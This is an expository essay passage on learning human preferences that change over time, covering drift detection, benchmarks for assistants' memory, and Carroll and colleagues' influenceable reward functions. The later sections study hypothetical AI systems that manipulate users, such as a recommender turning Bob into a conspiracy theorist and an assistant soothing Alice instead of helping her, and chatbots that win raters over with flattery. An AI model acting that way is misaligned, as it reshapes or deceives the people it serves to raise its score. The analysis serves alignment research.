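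In *Violent Conflict and Behavior* (2012), the economist Maarten Voors and colleagues studied about 300 people in 35 communities in Burundi after its civil war. People with more exposure to violence gave more to their neighbors, took more risks and were less willing to wait for a larger payment. Beliefs might well explain the impatience, since people who have seen neighbors killed have reason to doubt they will live to collect money later. Beliefs might also explain some of the generosity, if people in these communities thought their neighbors were in greater need. The risk-taking is harder to explain this way because participants knew the odds. However, the researchers had no measurements from before the war. They argued that the attacks had been largely indiscriminate, but if bolder people were more likely to stay in dangerous areas, some of the difference could have existed before the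 violence.

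## What a system learning human values can tell apart

Researchers can study why people's choices changed by interviewing them, following them for years or comparing them with neighbors who face the same prices. A system that learns a person's preferences to recommend films or answer questions often has only a record of their past choices, and it has to act on that record the next time they open the app.

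### One reward function for two periods

Designers usually represent what a person wants with a single reward function that doesn't change over time. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the existing practice in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. But the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that human preferences "constantly drift".

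The usual formula for learning from comparisons, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is

probability of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward. Suppose a woman chooses between a documentary and a comedy every evening. She picks the documentary 80% of the time for 50 evenings, and 30% of the time for the next 50. If a designer fits the two periods separately, the documentary's reward is 1.39 higher than the comedy's in the first and 0.85 lower in the second. If the designer fits one function to all 100 evenings, the difference is 0.20 and the predicted share is 55%. That is 25 points too low for the first period and 25 points too high for the second.

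The pooled function also ranks the options wrongly for her present choices. It still scores the documentary higher, so a system that always recommends the higher-scoring option will offer her a documentary every evening, although she now picks one on only three evenings in ten. The scores are so close that they make her look nearly indifferent, but she never was.

A system can easily notice that something changed, because these 100 choices are about 570,000 times as probable if her rate fell from 80% to 30% as if it was 55% throughout. Finding out what changed is hard.

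### Five explanations for the same evenings

At least five things could have happened to her:

- **New information.** She learned that many of the service's documentaries contain staged scenes, and she cares about accuracy.
- **False information.** She read the same thing about the service, but it isn't true.
- **Changed circumstances.** A new job leaves her tired, and documentaries take concentration.
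- **Lapses.** A comedy starts automatically when she opens the app, and she often watches it while still preferring the documentary.
- **A changed fundamental preference.** She used to enjoy learning how the world works for its own sake, and now she doesn't.

Any of these could produce exactly the same choices. A drop of 2.23 in the documentary's relative value lowers her chance of choosing it from 80% to 30%, whether the drop comes from a belief, tiredness or a change of taste. Lapsing on 62.5% of evenings would have the same effect if she otherwise chose as before, since 0.8 × 0.375 is 0.3.

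The explanations come apart when something else changes. In the simplest version of each, with only one cause at work, she would choose documentaries at these rates:

| Explanation | She learns the truth about the service | She has a week off work | She picks the film in the morning, with autoplay off | She is offered a documentary she knows is unstaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New information | 30% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
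| False information | 80% | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| Changed circumstances | 30% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Lapses | 30% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Changed fundamental preference | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A system can learn more from a few evenings on which the explanations predict different choices than from years of evenings on which they predict the same ones. Suppose she learns the truth and then picks documentaries on eight of ten evenings. That result is about 200 times as probable if false information was the cause as it is under any explanation that leaves her at 30%. Another thousand ordinary evenings at 30% would not favor any of the five explanations.

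The row for a changed fundamental preference is 30% all the way across, so a system can conclude that her preference changed only by elimination. It would reach the same conclusion if the real cause were something its designers had left off the list, such as a new television that makes subtitles hard to read. This is a reason to ask her. She might mention the staged scenes or the new job, or say that she keeps meaning to watch the documentary. Her saying that she wouldn't want to watch a documentary even if she were rested and knew it was accurate would be positive evidence of a changed preference. It wouldn't be conclusive, because people can be wrong about themselves, as many of the young smokers who expected to quit were.

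Real cases will also be messier than the table. She may not believe the correction, or the false report may have permanently put her off documentaries, much as the letter about a death ended someone's taste for company. In the second case, she would stay at 30% after learning the truth. If a system concluded from this that false information had played no part, it would be wrong about the cause but right about what she now wants.

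### Two opposite errors

A designer who assumes that preferences are stable will treat a real change as noise. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this assumption by training a language model on 10,000 comparisons between answers, spread over 100 time steps. Partway through, a second automatic judge with different preferences replaced the first, and the trained model was tested on whether it had learned the second judge's preferences. Standard training gives old and new comparisons equal weight, so it handles the conflict between them as if some of the labels were mistakes. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, standard methods were as much as 20% less accurate than a method that gave old data less weight.

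A designer who assumes that every change in behavior is a change in values makes the opposite mistake. If the system ignores the woman's first 50 evenings and fits only the last 50, it will predict her choices well. But if she stopped choosing documentaries because of a false report, it will keep serving her comedies when it could have told her that the report was false. If she was tired, it will record that she dislikes documentaries, even though she will choose them again on her first free weekend.

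This mistake is harder to discover than the first because the forecasts look accurate. It can also keep the system from getting the feedback needed to correct it, even if the recommendations don't affect her tastes. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) notes that a system choosing among responses gets feedback only on the one it selects. If the system stops offering documentaries, it will get no feedback showing that she would have started choosing them again.

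Why a person's preferences changed can matter even when the system has learned both the old and new preferences. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), an economic study of what people choose to find out, suggests judging a person's welfare by the earlier preferences if the person later gives in to temptation, but by the later ones if illness or parenthood altered their circumstances. A system that detects only a change in choices can't apply either rule.

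### Why more choices may not settle it

One might hope that enough data, gathered in enough situations, would eventually reveal what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that it would not, unless the designers add assumptions of their own. They described a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, a complete rule for what the person does in each situation:

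p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. Imagine someone who always chooses comedies. She may like comedies and be good at getting what she likes, hate them and be perfectly bad at getting what she likes, or care about nothing and choose comedies by reflex. All three descriptions fit everything she does and everything she would do in any other situation. The proof assumes the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't help tell them apart.

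The same reasoning applies to change over time. Given any reward function, one planner would produce the woman's first 50 choices and another would produce her last 50. Her choices alone therefore can't show whether her reward function changed. This is the most general form of the relabelling objection to Stigler and Becker.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that we can't choose between these descriptions by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any planner and reward function that together yield the policy must contain about as much information as the policy itself. The absurd descriptions contain hardly any more; "She does π and wants nothing", for example, adds only a few words. A sensible description is probably longer, because it has to specify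 which of her actions are mistakes and why. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, so that she wants the opposite of what we thought and always aims to miss it, adds almost nothing to the length.

The claim about simplicity is less certain than the rest. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that makes the sensible description the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann called these results "semi-formal" and claimed them only for reasonable languages.

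They concluded that designers need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake. These can't be derived from observation, but they need not be arbitrary, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. They are also hard to avoid. Even asking the woman what she wants relies on one, because her answer is just more behavior unless we assume that she usually tries to tell the truth.

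Later studies examined how accurate the assumptions have to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far a person's behavior can depart from each standard model before the model leads to faulty conclusions about the reward function. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring rewards from behavior.) *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) assumes that no model of human behavior will ever be free of error. It adds that some errors don't matter if the aim is only to imitate the person, since the inferred preferences then need not be the real ones. They do matter if a system is supposed to help her get what she wants in new situations.

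Allowing rewards to vary over time adds even more possible descriptions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows them down with assumptions about structure, for example that the reward function switched as few times as possible. This turns Stigler and Becker's preference for stability into a default that the data can override. Under that assumption, a designer would describe the woman's 100 evenings with one switch instead of dozens, but would still count the switch as a change in reward, whatever caused it.

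### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Two years before that impossibility result, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) showed how much a few sensible assumptions can achieve. It described a person by several unknowns: what she values, what she believes, how strongly she favors immediate rewards, whether she foresees her own temptations, and how random her choices are. It therefore didn't have to assume that people know the facts and, apart from random slips, act on their preferences. A computer calculated how probable the observed actions were under each combination of unknowns, then used Bayes' rule to find the most likely combinations.

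Their examples involve people walking through a small town to find lunch. In one, a person takes a long route past a noodle shop, which is closed, and ends up at a vegetarian café. She may have taken that route to avoid passing a tempting donut store, or she may have wanted noodles, not known that the shop was closed, and settled for the café. What we can conclude about her preferences depends on her beliefs. If she was confident that the shop was open, she probably likes noodles a lot, but if she knew it was closed, her route reveals nothing about whether she likes them.

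In another example, someone eats at a donut store twice and at the café once. A method that counts choices would infer that she prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because the pattern fits someone who gives in when a donut is close at hand and avoids the temptation when she can. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also thought she preferred the café. Both figures are only slightly above half, which is reasonable given so few trips.

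Joint inference is most useful when there is evidence about beliefs as well as choices. Suppose a system assigns equal probability to the documentary watcher having been misled and to her tastes having changed. It then receives data showing that she opened an article about staged scenes the day before her choices shifted. If the probability that she would open such an article is 0.9 if she was misled and 0.05 if her tastes changed, the odds that she was misled rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%.

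However, the method of Evans and colleagues can only infer explanations that its designers included, and their model holds each person's utility function fixed. It would therefore have to attribute the woman's new habits to beliefs, temptation or noise. A designer could let the utility function change too, but would then have to specify in advance how likely such changes are.

False beliefs also affect the ratings that companies use to train AI systems. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines raters' beliefs about the abilities of the system they are training. Someone who thinks a robot will slip on a steep path may prefer that it take a longer route, but would change her answer if she knew how well it climbs. In an experiment, prompting human raters to hold different beliefs about the system's abilities changed the preferences they stated. The paper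 also shows that training on preferences based on false beliefs can produce worse behavior.

People may also be uncertain about their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer who samples many genres before settling on thrillers. Earlier work on human error mostly assumed that the way people choose stays the same. In this paper, it can change while the reward function stays fixed.

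What the system can learn depends on how the person learns. If we know only that her average loss from imperfect choices shrinks toward zero, the system can do almost as well as she does by assuming that her latest choice is her favorite. But no method is guaranteed to discover how much she values the other options, because the total error may keep growing in proportion to the number of choices. If we can also assume that she chooses by something like the Bradley-Terry formula, using increasingly accurate estimates of her own tastes, the system can work out how much she values each option from how often she picks it.

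As in the experiment with invented fruits, tastes are assumed to be fixed. Such a system will therefore treat someone who has come to like thrillers more as someone who has discovered that she always liked them.

### How to track a preference that moves

A system can also follow the changes without first explaining them, most simply by giving old choices less weight. Son and colleagues multiply the influence of each comparison by a number γ below 1 for every time step since it was made. With γ at 0.95, a choice loses half its weight in about 14 steps. For the documentary watcher, the system's estimate would fall from 80% to 59% ten evenings after the change and to 34% after 50.

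Discounting makes the estimate noisier, because the system gives less and less weight to useful evidence even when nothing changes. With a discount factor of 0.95, the estimate can never be more precise than an ordinary average of about 39 choices. Son and colleagues nevertheless found that their method did as well as standard training when preferences were stable. A variant called a sliding window ignores everything older than a set age.

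Discounting assumes that old choices become less relevant as time passes, whatever happened in between. Son and colleagues list new information, changes in who is being asked, and social influence as causes of drift, and their formula treats them all alike. This works badly for temporary changes. If the woman's new job becomes less tiring after a year, her choices from before she took it are the best guide to what she will now watch, but the system gives them almost no weight.

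Change-point detection instead keeps all the data until there is evidence of a break. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names CUSUM, a classical method, as one of its foundations. To detect a drop from 80% to 30% in how often she picks documentaries, a system keeps a running total that starts at zero. Each documentary adds ln(0.3 ÷ 0.8), or −0.98, and each comedy adds ln(0.7 ÷ 0.2), or 1.25. Whenever the total falls below zero, the system resets it to zero. While she still picks documentaries 80% of the time, the total stays low. After the change, it rises by about 0.58 an evening. If the alarm goes off when the total reaches 7, the system will detect the change after about 12 evenings, and false alarms will on average be more than 1,000 evenings apart.

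This method assumes that changes are sudden, but not that they have any particular cause. It works best if the designers know roughly what the new behavior would look like. The same paper treats detecting a change and deciding how to respond as separate steps, so the system can investigate the cause in between. Knowing the date of the change helps, since the system can check whether she started a job or read an article that week.

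Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy combine detection with selective forgetting. Their system predicts how much a user will like a response and compares the prediction with the user's rating. For each user, it also keeps a running average of its errors:

new average = 0.3 × old average + 0.7 × latest error

When an error is larger than the user's average, the system becomes less certain about the features of that response and explores more, but keeps its confidence in unrelated features. So if a user who wanted short, formal answers starts to want long ones, the system can relearn the preferred length without forgetting that she likes formality. In a test using ratings that 1,500 people had given to answers from 21 language models, with simulated shifts in some users' preferences, the system scored 4.0 points higher under moderate drift than a method that always picks the answer with the best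 predicted rating. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount or discard all old data equally.

This approach assumes that most of a person's preferences stay the same when some change. That assumption fits the case for real change better than wholesale forgetting does, because the case needs only one changed preference. But a large error doesn't show what caused it. A user may want long answers because she wrongly believes that short ones are unreliable, or because she has come to enjoy detail, and the system will make the same errors either way.

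A designer can also model the reward itself as drifting. After each choice, the system moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward what it has just seen. If the fraction is a tenth, it closes half of any gap in about seven choices. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains why the fraction should stay constant. If it shrank as data accumulated, as it does in an ordinary average, the system would eventually stop responding to change. Some delay is unavoidable. In *PREFER* (2026), which studies personalized review summaries, a simulated user's interest moved steadily from one aspect of a product to another, and the estimates lagged behind.

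Studies of animals show why a changing reward function shouldn't automatically count as a change in fundamental preferences. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) analyzed the movements of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth where they could get water at most once every 90 seconds. Earlier methods assumed either that rewards vary smoothly or that an animal switches between goals regardless of what came before. Sheng and colleagues let the chance of a switch depend on the animal's whole history, and predicted its moves better than the rival methods they tested. They identified three goals: getting water, going home and exploring. A mouse that heads home after drinking has a new goal, but it may value water as much as before and be less thirsty.

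In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) inferred how mice's internal rewards changed, suddenly or gradually, as the animals learned a labyrinth with cues. Since the mice were learning, some of the inferred change in rewards could be a change in what they expected to find. A mouse that has learned that a cue leads to water will run toward the cue, and a model that leaves out the mouse's beliefs has to represent this as the cue becoming more rewarding.

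### Assistants that remember their users

People now talk with the same AI assistant for months, so an assistant may have to use statements that are no longer true of the user. *WASP* (2026) gives some evidence that a language model predicts a user's text better after reading that user's recent material than after reading older material. On one of two datasets, its prediction error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 2.45 with the user's most recent material, 2.50 with the user's oldest and 2.54 with another user's. Switching from the user's oldest material to the newest helped about as much as switching from another user's material to the user's oldest. This may be because users' tastes changed, or because people write about the same topics for a while.

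*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether assistants notice changed preferences. It uses six months of generated conversation for each of 360 simulated users. A life event changes what a user wants, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. For example, one user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. The assistant must pick the reply the user would now like best from five options. When a preference has changed, one of the options usually fits the old preference.

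The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, where guessing would give 20%. Ten models did worse than guessing, partly because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history. If errors were spread evenly, the outdated preference would account for 25% of wrong answers. All 25 models chose it more often than that, but the average was only 29.2%. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, so most of the difficulty has nothing to do with change.

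A further test on 200 of the changed preferences used two newer models and isolated the problem better:

| What the model could read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full six months | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

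The models were failing to infer the new preference from the event, since stating the change helped but removing the irrelevant conversations didn't. People found this inference easier. For each of 60 questions, three annotators read the old preference and the user's messages about the event, and at least two picked the intended new preference 87% of the time.

To decide how often life events should change preferences, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six preferences before a new experience they had planned, and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of these experiences, between two and five of the ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure would have been 70% with a threshold of one point and 7% with a threshold of four. The estimate has no baseline from periods when nothing new happened, so some of the movement may be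 ordinary fluctuation. And someone who tries climbing and then rates strenuous exercise more highly may have discovered a taste she already had.

Li and colleagues cite Stigler and Becker's view that tastes are stable, but their simulation treats each of these changes as a change in preference. The new chief executive could just as well enjoy Socratic discussion as much as ever but have less time for it. Direct advice is the right answer on the benchmark either way, but the difference would matter to an assistant planning her vacation, when she would have more time.

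Other benchmarks focus on changes in circumstances. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user who enjoys cycling to work mentions months later that she has broken her leg. The model must say whether she still cycles to work, respond to a request for a maintenance plan for the bike she supposedly rides every day, and help with this week's commute. The best model tested handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. The right response is to stop suggesting the bike for now. An assistant that deleted her love of cycling from its memory might pass the test but then fail to suggest cycling once her leg healed.

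*PairPref* (2026) comes closer to testing this distinction. It contains 1,227 pairs of situations in which a user's preference stays the same but should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who loves spicy food might ask for a dinner recipe for herself and then for one to cook for a toddler. To do well, an assistant must set the preference aside without concluding that the user no longer has it. *WASP* also includes a test with 3,000 film-rating histories, in which new ratings reverse some of a user's earlier preferences, confirm others and don't mention the rest. A model must change only the reversed ones.

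None of these benchmarks separates changed beliefs from changed preferences. They have no users who ask for something different because they were misinformed and would change back if they learned the truth. Even the theoretical framework that Carroll and colleagues designed for changing preferences combines preferences, beliefs and emotions into a single "cognitive state". A benchmark could test for this difference using pairs of users who make identical requests, one because they have come to dislike documentaries and the other because they have read a false report about them. The assistant would have to predict what each user would choose after learning the truth, and would score well only if it told the misinformed user about the error and did not try to change the other user's new taste.

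## Whose preferences count when a system can change them

An assistant may change what a user watches by correcting a false report about documentaries, or by talking a user who is already well informed into liking them again. Whether the second kind of influence needs a different justification from the first depends on whether people's fundamental preferences can change.

If only a user's information ever changes, her fundamental preferences stay fixed, and a system can aim at what she would want if she were well informed. The system can then influence her wrongly only by misinforming her, either by telling her falsehoods or by leaving out facts that matter. If she expects talking to a shop's chatbot to raise, on average, the value she puts on the shop's products, she should suspect that the chatbot does more than inform her.

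In Stigler and Becker's view, a system can also harm a user by changing her circumstances. A video app might leave her needing two hours of clips to get the enjoyment she used to get from one, much as a heroin user comes to need more of the drug for the same euphoria. Her preferences among commodities, such as enjoyment, would stay the same, so designers would still have a single standard for judging the app.

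If fundamental preferences change, there may be no single standard for which of a person's preferences count. She can know all the relevant facts and still want one thing before a change and something else after it. An honest system can also alter what motivates her. In Dietrich and List's cake counter example, an assistant could draw the customer's attention to health by mentioning it, or keep her mind on sweetness by describing the icing, without telling her anything false or new.

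### A reward function that the system can influence

Carroll and colleagues started from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and one reward function that scores every step. Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, and gives each θ its own reward function:

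next state and next θ depend on the current state, the current θ and the system's action

reward for a step, as judged from θ = R_θ(state, action, next state)

This notation can represent how a person in one frame of mind judges a step she will go through in another. For instance, someone who is sober now can object to what she will enjoy when she is drunk.

In their main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he is in his natural state of mind at the next step. His rewards are as follows:

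| Bob's state of mind when he judges the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Let each step be a day, and suppose the designers score each day by the reward function Bob has on that day. He starts in his natural state. Over ten days, the totals are

conspiracy theories every day: −100 + 9 × 100 = 800

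nothing every day: 10 × 10 = 100

A system trained to maximize this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objected at the start. It will do so without being told to, because changing Bob is the most effective way to raise the total. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time.

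To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened without it. Carroll and colleagues compare how a person's reward function changes under the system with how it would have changed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for it causes a difference between the two. This definition includes influence that is a side effect rather than a means to the objective. It is hard to apply to a recommender because a recommender has to show the user something, and it isn't obvious which selection counts as doing nothing.

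Learning Bob's reward function at the start and scoring everything by it doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because the result depends on his state at that point. If he is in his natural state, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will show him conspiracy theories every day and draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again later may not help, since he may repeat the preference that the system has maintained.

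Scoring by the initial reward function can also push people away from the preferences they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. If an assistant encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, with a reward of −10 per step. The assistant keeps encouraging him because the designers are still using his original reward function.

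Another possible remedy is to make the system plan less far ahead. This works in Bob's case if the system plans only two days ahead, because converting him then earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. But over three days, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the change raises the best possible long-run average reward, a system that plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause it.

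Short horizons have dangers too, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the site less tomorrow. A system that considers only today's reward will use the headline, while one that looks further ahead may not. A longer horizon thus makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to increase reward, but it also makes the system count any reward they later lose.

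### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues then compared eight objectives that designers might adopt once they accept that reward functions change. They proposed two of these themselves, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD (short for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability).

| Objective | How designers score the system | Best policy toward Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
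| Real-time reward | By his reward function at each step | Show conspiracy theories | Favors changing people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | By his reward function at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | By his reward function at the start | Do nothing | Locks preferences in, or makes the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the reward functions he would have had without the system | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would alone |
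| Constrained real-time reward | By his reward function at each step, with a ban on altering how it evolves | Do nothing | May rule out nearly every useful action |
| Myopic reward | By his present reward only | Do nothing | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Requires the designers to decide which preferences are correct |
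| ParetoUD | By all the reward functions he could have, none of which may rate the system worse than no system | Do nothing | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD in effect gives each of a person's possible selves a veto over policies. From the policies that no self vetoes, the designers choose one that they can't improve for any self without making it worse for another. With Bob's numbers, his natural self vetoes any policy that ever shows him conspiracy theories, which leaves only inaction.

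Most of the eight objectives protect Bob, but this doesn't show that they are good in general. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she is energized, she is glad of such nudges, even those she gets when she is too tired to want them. Her rewards are the same as Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories, so any objective that depends only on rewards must treat the two cases alike. Many people would find the nudge at least defensible, so the model is missing whatever distinguishes her case from Bob's.

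A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. This assumes that we can add up rewards over time and that a rating of 100 means the same in both states of mind. Relying on real-time reward also gives each self a reason to exaggerate. To protect himself over ten days, Bob's natural self would have to rate the first day below −800, and over 100 days, below −8,900. His other self could respond by raising its own ratings, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never settle.

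Designers could also try to keep a single fixed reward function by making it depend on the person's state of mind. Carroll and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the function may depend on the whole history of what happened. As with Stigler and Becker's commodities, a description with stable preferences is always available. But designers can write such a function only after deciding which preferences count and how to score a life in which preferences change.

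A change in θ also need not be a change in fundamental preferences, because θ includes beliefs and moods. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's new reward function rests on false beliefs, and someone who thinks that only people's information changes, not their fundamental preferences, can dismiss it. Diana may want health as much as ever but find exercise harder when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues find it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward. They suggest that designers who model beliefs separately could score every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct, so that deceiving her would not raise the score. Derek's case is harder to dismiss as a change of belief, at least if he knew from the start that poetry would make him unhappy and only later came to care.

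### Earlier, current and later preferences

In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, the philosopher Voorhoeve examines a preference change in which nobody is misinformed. He distinguishes a person's *limited preferences*, which rank situations while her preferences stay the same, from her *extended preferences*, which also rank the preferences she might come to have. For example, two people may enjoy exactly the same dishes, but only one would gladly exchange a love of food for a love of music.

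Preference change causes difficulty when extended preferences change, but not when only limited preferences do. Voorhoeve imagines a woman who cares only about pleasure and who loses her taste for fish and acquires one for steak. We should take her to the steak house, because that now gives her more of the pleasure she has wanted all along. Her underlying preference stays the same, like that of Stigler and Becker's consumer.

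In Voorhoeve's example, Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's preferences. Voorhoeve uses choices between gambles to score each possible life from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. As an artist, Paul gives his present life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. He would enjoy the banker's life, but he doesn't want to become someone who cares nothing for art. If he became a banker, he would give that life 1. Voorhoeve assumes that the change would not come from coercion, damage to Paul's thinking or an unduly limited environment. Suppose a careers assistant could honestly steer him toward business school.

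The *earlier preferences* standard rules this out for the assistant, since 0.3 is less than 0.8. The best argument for this standard is that people have an important interest in shaping who they become. Someone committed to a friend or a cause also wants to stay committed, and Voorhoeve thinks a life without such concerns would lack much of what matters to most people. The main objection is that the standard still applies after Paul has changed. If he becomes a banker anyway, it implies that turning him back into an artist would benefit him, although he would then see this as a loss.

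The *current preferences* standard judges each stage of a life by the preferences the person has at that stage. By this standard, the assistant should steer Paul into banking, since 1 is more than 0.8. The standard has the advantage of always matching a person's own view of how well her life is going. But it gives no weight to the artist's wish to remain an artist, and it counts any change a system makes to someone's preferences as progress if the new ones are easier to satisfy. It also requires comparing scores from two different scales, which is possible only if we stipulate that the best possible life under every set of preferences scores 1.

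Averaging the two doesn't solve these problems. Voorhoeve considers weighting preferences by how long a person holds them. If Paul is an artist for 30 years and then a banker for 10, this weighting implies that evening classes in art appreciation would improve his life as a banker, even though he sees no value in them.

A system could judge everything in retrospect, by a person's *later preferences*. People often learn from experience, and a parent or a recovered addict may understand her earlier choices better than she did when she made them. But the system can then improve its score by changing the person who will do the judging. Changing Bob would raise its score even over a single day, because he would afterwards rate the day at 100 rather than 10. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant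 trained to maximize her later satisfaction learns to soothe her worries about her health instead, and she ends up truly satisfied. They see a similar risk in training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, because flattery, an air of authority or a convenient omission can win a rater over before she gives her rating.

### Informed preferences and endorsed changes

None of these standards requires the person to have her facts right. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that people's welfare consists in getting what they prefer on the basis of accurate information and careful judgment. The preferences must also meet consistency conditions, such as transitivity. Fumagalli doesn't require complete information or unlimited reasoning ability. A fully informed version of someone might be so different from her that its preferences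 would have little bearing on what is good for her.

The best case for *informed preferences* is that people who act on accurate information tend to get more of what they want. The standard explains why a system shouldn't profit from Bob's false beliefs and should correct the false report about documentaries. Fumagalli also answers critics who say it presupposes a perfectly rational agent hidden inside each of us. One approach, which Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009, ranks one option above another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. It leaves the options unranked when people's choices vary with irrelevant features of the situation, unless some of those choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about the options.

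The main objection is that information may not settle which preferences count when preferences change. Fumagalli answers five objections, but none concerns change over time. Paul the artist and Paul the banker can know the same facts about both lives and each have consistent preferences. If he chose art before the change and banking after it, Bernheim and Rangel's approach would not rank either life above the other, unless we could treat the change as irrelevant or one of his choices as a mistake. Information may also change preferences, as the letter did when it ended someone's taste for company. We would then have to decide whether her informed preferences are the ones she had before she read it, adjusted for the news, or the ones she had afterwards.

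The remaining option is to allow only changes the person would endorse. A system could then alter Diana's habits if she wanted to become someone who exercises, but would have to leave Paul's love of art alone. This fits Voorhoeve's argument that people care about which preferences they have. It also allows improvement, which a ban on all influence does not. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model represents such wishes only indirectly, because its reward functions can't score a change from one reward function to another.

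The objection is that endorsement changes too. When Alice first asked for help, her later eating habits would have horrified her, but by the end she approves of them. If only later endorsement were required, a system could produce the approval along with the change. Requiring only prior endorsement would rule out changes that people learn to value only by living through them, as many parents do. Requiring both selves to agree is close to ParetoUD, which blocks the worst abuses but also many changes people would be glad of. A rule about the process would help, such as Voorhoeve's exclusion of coercion and damage to a person's thinking, but it would still allow the assistant to steer Paul into banking by honest means.

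Voorhoeve concludes that we should stop measuring welfare by preferences alone. He proposes a list of goods that people with different values can recognize, including health, leisure, success in one's main pursuits, and the conditions that let people keep or develop the values they want to have. Making someone easier to please is not enough to satisfy such a list. The list uses the same weights for everyone, so it won't fully respect each person's view of her own good. Voorhoeve replies that no measure based on preferences can do this either once extended preferences change. Carroll and colleagues, citing *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, similarly allow that reward functions may be a poor way to express norms or the terms people would agree to live by.

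Some work from 2026 focuses on overseeing how preferences form rather than choosing a target. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system can satisfy everything people say they want either by respecting their agency or by shaping what they come to want, and that we can't tell which from satisfaction alone. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this concern to whole societies, whose norms also change while a system's target stays fixed. It cites Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat alignment as "regulating how AI systems influence the evolution of human preferences". This approach still requires a choice among standards, because regulators would need some way to tell good influence from bad. It also makes it important to know how much AI systems can change people, and what they change.

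### What AI persuasion changes

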